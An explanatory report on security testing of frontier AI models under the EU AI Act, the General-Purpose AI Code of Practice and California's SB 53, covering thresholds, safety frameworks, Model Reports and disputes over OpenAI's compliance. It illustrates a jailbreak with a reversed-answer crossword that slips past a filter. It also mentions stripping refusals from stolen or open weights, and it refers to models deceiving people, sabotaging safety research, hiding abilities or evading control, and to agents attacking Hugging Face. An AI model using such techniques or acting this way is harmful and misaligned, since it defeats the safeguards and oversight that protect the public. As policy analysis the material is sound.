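# Security testing of frontier AI models under the EU AI Act and California law

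## The two laws, whom they cover and what security testing means

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 place safety duties on companies that develop the most capable AI models. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024. The Act covers artificial intelligence generally, and one chapter deals with models themselves rather than the products that companies build on them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is officially called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

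Both laws require developers to report certain incidents to a public authority, and require the largest developers to deal with severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The AI Act also requires a covered developer to test its model by attacking it and to document the results. SB 53 does not require such testing, but the largest developers must publish how they assess and limit severe risks, and then do what they published. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 ("the Code") fills in much of what the Act leaves open. Companies sign it voluntarily, so its detailed rules on testing are commitments, not law.

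### Three activities under one name

People use "security testing" for three activities. Capability testing measures what a model can do when no safeguards restrict it, such as whether it can find an exploitable flaw in software. Safeguard testing checks whether the protections against harmful use work. Infrastructure testing checks whether an intruder or a dishonest employee could reach the computers that hold the model and copy its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

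Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot that may discuss any crime novel but must never reveal the murderer. The shop has trained the model to refuse such questions, and a separate program blocks any reply that contains the culprit's name. Both measures are safeguards. The shop then pays a few people to try to get the name out of the chatbot by any trick they can think of, which is red-teaming. The chatbot refuses when a tester asks outright, but when she asks for a crossword about the last chapter with every answer spelled backwards, it produces one, and the filter misses the reversed name. Her request is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. If the same request works for nearly every novel in the shop, she has found a universal jailbreak, which is much more serious because customers need no skill to repeat it.

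None of this establishes whether the chatbot knows how the novels end. A refusal looks the same whether or not the model has the knowledge, so capability testers prefer to work on a version without safeguards and try to draw out its best performance, which is called elicitation. Infrastructure matters because even safeguards that test very well give very little protection once the weights are stolen. A thief who copies the weights leaves the filter behind on the shop's server and can stop the model from refusing with a little retraining.

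The legal terms do not match these divisions exactly. Article 55 of the AI Act requires "adversarial testing", which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm. The term covers tests of both capabilities and safeguards. The same article separately requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code uses "safety" for measures that govern how a model behaves and "security" for protection against theft and tampering. SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to cover capability thresholds, the effectiveness of mitigations and the security of unreleased weights, among other subjects.

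"Safeguard" can also mean more than a trained refusal or a filter. In July 2026 the EU adopted a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not designed for this purpose if they foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The recitals to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions and systems that detect abuse. The ban applies to finished AI systems, not general-purpose models as such, but developers use the same safeguards against requests for help with weapons or hacking.

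### How the European rules arose

The European Commission designed its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act mainly for products with a set purpose, such as software that screens job applications. Parliament and Council were still working on the text when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they added a chapter on general-purpose AI models. These models can perform many tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start on staggered dates.

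The Act's duties for models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its powers to request information, obtain access to a model and order a recall began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), an explainer on a website about the Act. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

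The law of July 2026, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change these dates. The European Parliament and Council left Articles 51 to 55 untouched, along with the article on fines for model providers and the 2027 deadline for older models. The law firm Steptoe also reads the amendments as neither suspending nor deferring the duties on general-purpose models. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, told its members that the enforcement powers had become fully applicable on 2 August 2026 as planned. The law did postpone other duties, including those for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment or that manufacturers build into medical devices. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

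The Omnibus did change one provision in the chapter on models. It removed the Commission's power under the original Article 56(6) to approve a code of practice by a formal implementing act and give it general validity throughout the Union. The Commission now assesses whether a code adequately covers the duties in the Act, and publishes its assessment. The Omnibus also extends the supervision of the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for general-purpose models, to certain AI systems that a model's provider builds on that model, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. A company that sells both a model and a chatbot based on it will therefore mostly deal with one European supervisor for both, though the legislators kept exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and regulated products.

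### How the Californian law arose

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care against critical harms, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The Legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous and that a law based on models' size and cost could give the public a false sense of security.

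When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he would work with a group of academic experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. It emphasized transparency, along with whistleblower protection, incident reporting and third-party assessment. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted much of this approach, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto.

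In SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledges the report by citing the group's "sound principles" among its findings. The Legislature also declares that it intends to create more transparency, but that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". SB 1047 would have made due care an enforceable duty, whereas SB 53 includes it only in this declaration of intent. SB 53 also drops the earlier bill's requirements for an audit and a shutdown capability. Newsom's objection in his veto message still applies to the law he signed, since SB 53 selects models by size and its main duties fall on companies with high revenue.

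### The standing of the Code and who has signed it

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with industry, academics and civil society, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission describes the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance, and promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes would.

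"Adequate" does not mean that adherence to the Code is conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The drafters stated this among the Code's objectives, and in the Omnibus the European Parliament and Council wrote that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Such a presumption would mean that a company following the text counts as compliant until an authority shows otherwise. The Act attaches it to harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and to common specifications, which the Commission adopts itself. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* accordingly describes the Code as a bridge until standards for general-purpose models exist. A signatory that follows the Code to the letter has a good argument that it complied,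 but the AI Office can still conclude that it broke the Act.

Under Article 55, a provider that does not join the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess. Companies that join the Code still have to comply with the Act, as Kroet (2025) pointed out in Euronews.

She put the Commission's count on 1 August 2025 at some 26 companies. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21, noting that new signatories may take time to appear but giving no reason for the lower number. The list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed,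 initial signatories released*, reported that Meta had declined while its main American rivals signed, and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went well beyond the scope of the Act.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few providers whose models fall into the Act's top category. Many signatories are small European firms with no models of that size, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how much testing the Code governs. Perhaps half a dozen signatories, all large developers, matter for testing.

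### Which models and companies fall under the laws

Both laws sort models by training compute, the number of elementary calculations that a computer performs while the model learns. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, its developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

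In the EU the lowest threshold is 10^23 operations of training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it exceeds that threshold and can generate language, or images or video from text. This criterion is only indicative. A model trained with ten times as much compute is not general-purpose if all it can do well is transcribe speech. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

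Security testing becomes compulsory for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the category above ordinary general-purpose models. A model usually enters this category because its compute exceeds 10^25 operations, at which point the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Article 51, as reproduced in Prighter's *General-purpose AI models*, also allows the Commission to designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria are listed in an annex to the Act and include the number of users as well as technical measures. A small but unusually capable model can therefore come under the full set of duties. The Act relieves open-source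 models of some paperwork, but not if they have systemic risk.

The 10^25 threshold is becoming outdated. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act. A threshold that stays too low covers companies well behind the leaders and spreads the AI Office's staff over more models. Raising it is also risky, because developers keep getting more capability from the same compute, and a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is no less capable now.

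Many companies modify someone else's model rather than train their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25, far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional. If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use one-third of the relevant threshold (10^23 or 10^25 operations) instead. A modifier's duties normally cover only its own changes. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the one-third line takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

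The one-third rule is not available to the original developer. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, further training by the same provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it takes. The Commission's approach is sensible for updates but awkward for some other changes. Removing the refusals from an openly published model takes only a tiny fraction of the original compute, so the change that matters most for safeguards falls far below the one-third threshold.

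California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature defined a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained general model) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train such a model and who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A person can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run. On a natural reading, "has used, or intends to use" excludes a company that lightly adapts another developer's frontier model, although the statute is not explicit on this point.

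California's law classes a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a wealthy parent cannot avoid this classification by placing the model in a small subsidiary. The EU has no revenue test for model providers, and their size affects at most how much detail the AI Office expects.

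SB 53 also has no counterpart to designation. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the law whatever it can do, and no California official can bring it in. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes, which only the Legislature can make.

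### Two definitions of severe risk

The thresholds determine who must act, and each law's definition of the danger determines what a developer has to look for. California's law defines the danger much more precisely.

SB 53 is concerned with "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must cause it by one of the following routes:

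- it gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone can find elsewhere in substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as loss of property.

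The words on human oversight narrow the law. A cyberattack that the model carries out by itself fits the second route. But if criminals direct a model step by step through an attack on a power grid and cause $2 billion in damage, a human has supervised the conduct throughout, so the case does not fit. It would qualify only if the model had also helped with a weapon or evaded control. This is a large gap, because criminals' use of AI for hacking is among the most discussed dangers of these models, and a developer that tested only for what the statute covers could skip testing for it.

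The AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly and vaguely than SB 53 defines catastrophic risk. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and the harm may accumulate over many small events. If thousands of employers used a model that discriminated, the harm could in principle qualify as a systemic risk, but SB 53 would not cover it.

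A provider cannot easily plan tests around so open a definition, and the Code narrows the task. Its signatories must always examine four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a model lowers the barriers for attackers or increases what they can achieve;
- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure;
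- harmful manipulation, where a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also follow a structured process to look for other systemic risks. The Code's four specified risks overlap with the routes in California's SB 53 on weapons and loss of control. They differ on cyberattacks, where the Code covers human attackers assisted by AI. They also differ on manipulation, which SB 53 covers only where an unsupervised model commits something like fraud or extortion on a catastrophic scale. In practice, a developer that prepares one set of tests for both regimes will have to base it on the European list.

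### Three invented developers

Three hypothetical companies show how the thresholds combine. Each released its model after 2 August 2025, offers it in the EU and does business in California, and none has trained or plans to train a larger model.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Revenue in the previous year | $2 billion | $100 million | $5 billion |
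| Position in the EU | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Position in California | Not covered | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| Statutory duty of adversarial testing | Yes, under the AI Act | Yes, under the AI Act | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Public safety framework under SB 53 | No | No | Yes |
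| Transparency report under SB 53 | No | Basic facts only | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Where it reports incidents | AI Office | AI Office and California | AI Office and California |

Alder's model used five times the compute of the European threshold, so Alder must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure. It also has the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Alder has no duties under California's SB 53, despite its $2 billion in revenue, because the revenue test applies only to companies that pass the compute test, and Alder does not.

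Birch might be a young company with wealthy investors and few customers. Its European duties are the same as Alder's, but in California it is a frontier developer and not a large one. When it releases a model, it must publish a short transparency report covering, for example, the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, a narrow class of events defined in the statute, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it may not silence or punish employees responsible for handling safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger. It does not have to write a safety framework or publish any assessment of severe risk. SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so it is unclear what sanction Birch would face for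 breaching its reporting duties.

Cedar has every duty in both systems. In California, it must do everything Birch must do, and also publish a safety framework and comply with it. Each of its transparency reports must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Cedar must send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company, by default every three months, and give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns. Only the EU AI Act directly requires Cedar to carry out adversarial tests. In California, what Cedar must test depends on what it has promised in its own framework.

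These positions can change. If Birch's revenue reaches $600 million in 2026, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027. If Alder trains its model with a further 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total comes to 1.1 × 10^26 and Alder comes under the Californian law, as a large frontier developer from the start. Because the status depends on intended as well as actual compute, Alder acquires it when it begins the additional training intending to reach that total, before the model passes the threshold.

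## Writing the safety framework and the release report

Cedar, the invented company that has every duty in both systems, must write two kinds of document about its testing. The first is a safety framework, a standing account of how Cedar assesses and limits severe risks, written before Cedar knows how a particular model will perform. The second accompanies a model's release and gives that model's test results. Under the Code this is the Model Report, which Cedar sends to the AI Office. In California it is the transparency report, which Cedar posts on its website. Anyone judging Cedar's testing will compare the release document with the framework.

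### The framework under the Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a signatory's framework must contain. The framework must describe in general terms how the signatory assesses and mitigates systemic risk, and must name and justify the trigger points at which the company runs extra, lighter evaluations of a model. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or which tools it has. For example, Cedar might run a set of automated tests each time the compute used in a training run doubles. A company that tests only at the end of training may discover a dangerous capability after its own staff have used the model for months. The lighter evaluations do not have to meet the Code's full standard, but the signatory must use their results to decide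 whether to broaden its assessment or start a full one. In any case, it must complete a full assessment before release.

The framework is built around risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The signatory must define tiers that it can measure, and at least one must be above the level its model has reached, so a signatory whose model reaches the top tier must add a higher one. For each tier, the framework describes in general terms the safeguards and security measures the signatory would need once a model reaches it.

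Signatories must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The forecasts help the AI Office check whether the planned safeguards will be ready in time. If Cedar expects to reach the next tier in about nine months but needs a year to build the safeguards for it, the AI Office can see the gap while there is still time to act.

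The framework must also record who is responsible for managing risk, how the company will update the document, and whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on decisions to proceed. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. If Cedar notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release on 5 April, the earlier deadline is 22 March, two weeks before release. The company must then give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days.

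After release, the signatory must review the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works or staff are not following it. The review covers any departures from the framework since the last review and the reasons for them.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

A tier describes how capable a model is, but a company can still release a very capable model if its safeguards are good enough. The Code therefore also requires each signatory to write and justify acceptance criteria, which are its rules for deciding whether the remaining risk is tolerable. These criteria must use tiers for the four risks that every signatory has to examine (weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation). A signatory may use different criteria only for other systemic risks, and only if tiers are unsuitable.

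The signatory must add a safety margin when it applies its criteria. The margin must allow for changes in the risk after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment and safeguards that work less well than expected. Suppose Cedar sets its next tier for cyber offence at solving 60% of a set of realistic hacking tasks, and its new model solves 52%. Earlier models gained up to 10 percentage points in the months after testing, as users built better tools around them. With a margin of 10 points, Cedar would treat the new model as having reached the tier. The Code contains no such figures and requires only that the margin be appropriate to the risk.

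Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. The rule covers development and use as well as release, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping a dangerous model in-house. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the company must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. The rule can require a company to stop, but its strictness depends on criteria that the company wrote. The AI Office can object that the criteria are too loose, but the Code contains no figure to support that objection.

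### What goes into the Model Report

The most important part of the Model Report is a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must also list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. For example, if a company argues that a model is safe because only vetted customers can use it, the company should state in the report that this argument would fail if it opened the model to everyone.

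The rest of the report supplies the evidence and background:

- a description of the model, its versions and its expected uses, with a specification of how it should behave, including the topics on which it should refuse;
- the results of all evaluations relevant to systemic risk, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation methods and any comparison with human performance;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the fully elicited model;
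- the safeguards and their limitations, and the security measures and the attackers they are meant to stop;
- reports from outside evaluators where available, or a justification for having used none;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, and any changes that affect risk more widely, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for humans to read.

Signatories must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A score can be low because the model lacks the capability, refused to answer or was cut off when the test software crashed, and a reader often cannot tell which from the score alone. Random selection stops the company from choosing flattering examples. Five samples are enough to reveal common faults but will miss most rare ones. The chance that at least one of the five shows a fault is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%,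 if the fault affects half of all runs, but 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, if it affects one run in twenty. The AI Office can ask for more samples and should do so in close cases.

The signatory must give the AI Office access to the report by the time of release, redacting only what national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, it may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately supply an interim version with the justification and any wider changes in risk.

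A signatory must update the report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples are new tools that make the model more capable, a serious incident involving a similar model, or better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, for instance when a model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

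Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when doing so is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive material.

### The Californian framework and transparency report

SB 53 makes a large frontier developer publish its framework in full, apart from redactions that are necessary for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The California Legislature listed ten subjects. The developer must describe how it approaches:

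1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
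6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. securing unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure through internal governance that staff carry out these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

The list overlaps heavily with the Code, but the statute's requirement is much weaker because a developer only has to describe its approach to each item. For example, it must describe its approach to thresholds, but the thresholds don't have to be measurable or include one that the model has not reached. Read literally, the statute could even allow a developer to satisfy the fifth item by explaining that it rarely uses third parties.

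A large frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The developer must summarize the risk assessments made under its framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators, and report any other steps it took to follow the framework. It may put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model. The law does not require raw results, samples or a justification for the release, and a developer that used no outside evaluators need only say so.

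The sixth item on the list gives developers much influence over when a report is due. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's essay for the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes a case in which this sort of criterion mattered. In February 2026, Google released a new version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its own framework to run new evaluations for any material increase in performance. When the group asked about them, Google first said the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further safety evaluations. It published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the release, and Gallagher suspects that the new mode had been running on that model all along.

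The transparency report covers models that the public can use. For internal use, developers send summaries to Cal OES every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule that they communicate in writing. Cal OES may show these summaries only to staff who need them, and they are exempt from the state's public-records law. They may well be the most valuable documents in the Californian system, because developers use their newest models internally before anyone outside can examine them. But the Legislature did not say how thorough an assessment must be, so a summary could be very short.

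### The duty to follow one's own framework

A company that publishes a plan voluntarily can usually drop it without legal consequences. But SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Once Cedar has promised in its framework to run a certain test before each release, skipping the test violates state law, even though the statute doesn't mention that test.

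Cedar may change the promise. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The text does not require it to publish the change before a release, so a developer could apparently loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later.

For large frontier developers, the separate ban on materially false or misleading statements also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances.

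This exemption applies only to the ban on false statements, not to the duty to comply. If Cedar honestly and reasonably misreads its own framework and announces that it has complied, the announcement is probably lawful, but the failure to comply may still be a breach. Much then depends on the meaning of the framework, which Cedar itself drafted.

### OpenAI's framework of 2026

Developers can write a single document for both regimes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the fuller framework it must give the AI Office. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which describes its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the laws require.

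The new framework has three tiers for most risks. For cyber offence, a Tier 1 model offers about as much help as public resources do, or gives material help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches Tier 2 if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Fixing the year is sensible, because a new model compared only with the previous one could seem to add little risk.

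The tier descriptions contain no scores. OpenAI sets performance levels on its tests in advance, and a model that reaches them may have crossed into a new tier. The company then considers expert red-teaming and other evidence before making what it calls a holistic judgment. This is reasonable when measurements are uncertain, but outsiders cannot work out the tier from the test results alone.

OpenAI accounts for the safety margin in two ways. It treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what the model can do, and it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. If the remaining risk is too high, it does not deploy the model without further mitigations. However, OpenAI does not specify in the section on mitigations which safeguards belong to which tier.

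OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks for which signatories of the Code must define measurable tiers. Judged by the public version alone, OpenAI falls short of the Code on this point, though the version it gives the AI Office may contain such tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and considers monitoring after release more useful than tests before it. That view has considerable merit, because a campaign to influence voters may consist of thousands of messages that are each harmless on their own.

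### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the duty to comply came before OpenAI had published this framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that within about a week the Midas Project publicly accused the company of breaching its Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53. Nolan's report mentions no formal filing with the state.

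The dispute was about one condition in the framework. OpenAI had classed the model as "High" for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, that classification required special safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had shown no such autonomy in indirect tests, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed with that conclusion.

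Critics did not accept the explanation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher notes that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

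OpenAI's position is also weak because the company admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. On its own reading, the safeguards therefore depend on a capability that it cannot reliably test for. It also handled uncertainty differently in the two parts of the rule. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* reports no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level for cybersecurity, but OpenAI treated it as High. On autonomy, the company left the safeguards out because it lacked positive evidence. A safety margin of the kind the Code requires would have favoured caution on both.

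None of this proves a breach of SB 53. If a court found the framework ambiguous, it might accept OpenAI's reading, and the explanation in the safety report would support a claim of good faith. The Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. As of November 2026, there appeared to be no public finding on the allegation.

A second dispute concerns the new framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. The Romanian magazine Capital gave more detail in *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had published no tiers under the new framework for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed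 these models under the Preparedness Framework, which the group says has no separate category for loss of control.

OpenAI denies this breach too, and says that it publishes its results in system cards and frameworks. The question is simpler than the one in February, because SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments made under the developer's framework, and OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its own. The system card should therefore summarize any assessment of loss of control made under that framework. If OpenAI made none, it has to explain how it complied with the framework.

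California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. Two of the complaint's allegations, still unproven, closely resemble the duties in SB 53. They are that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and that it misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told CBS News, for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

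### Disclosure or standards

Signatories to the Code commit to a standard of testing, while SB 53 requires developers to publish a method they choose themselves and to follow it.

| | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary commitment, which helps to show compliance with the AI Act | Binding law |
| Testing method | At least state of the art, with minimum requirements | The developer's choice |
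| Risk tiers | Measurable, with at least one that the model has not reached | The developer describes its thresholds |
| Condition for release | The signatory finds the risk acceptable under its own criteria | Only what the developer's framework contains |
| Main reader | The AI Office, which receives full documents | The public, which may receive redacted ones |

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further than either. It would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have found a developer's testing inadequate even if the developer had fully followed its own plan. OpenAI opposed the bill because checks before release would slow development, according to *OpenAI vuole maggiori controlli sui modelli AI* on the Italian news site Punto Informatico.

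The best argument for disclosure is that nobody yet knows which tests a law should prescribe. Developers understand their models better than legislators do, and a test that is demanding this year may be trivial the next. According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball considers the absence of prescribed methods arguably a strength of SB 53. The California Legislature also found that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A legal duty to disclose makes their reports easier to compare and gives legislators evidence for writing stricter rules later.

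Public disclosure also lets people without official powers check a company. The Midas Project, which could not inspect GPT-5.3-Codex or demand documents, compared two texts that OpenAI had published, found what looked like a contradiction, and got an answer from the company within days. An unredacted report that only the AI Office can read allows a much deeper examination, but by far fewer people.

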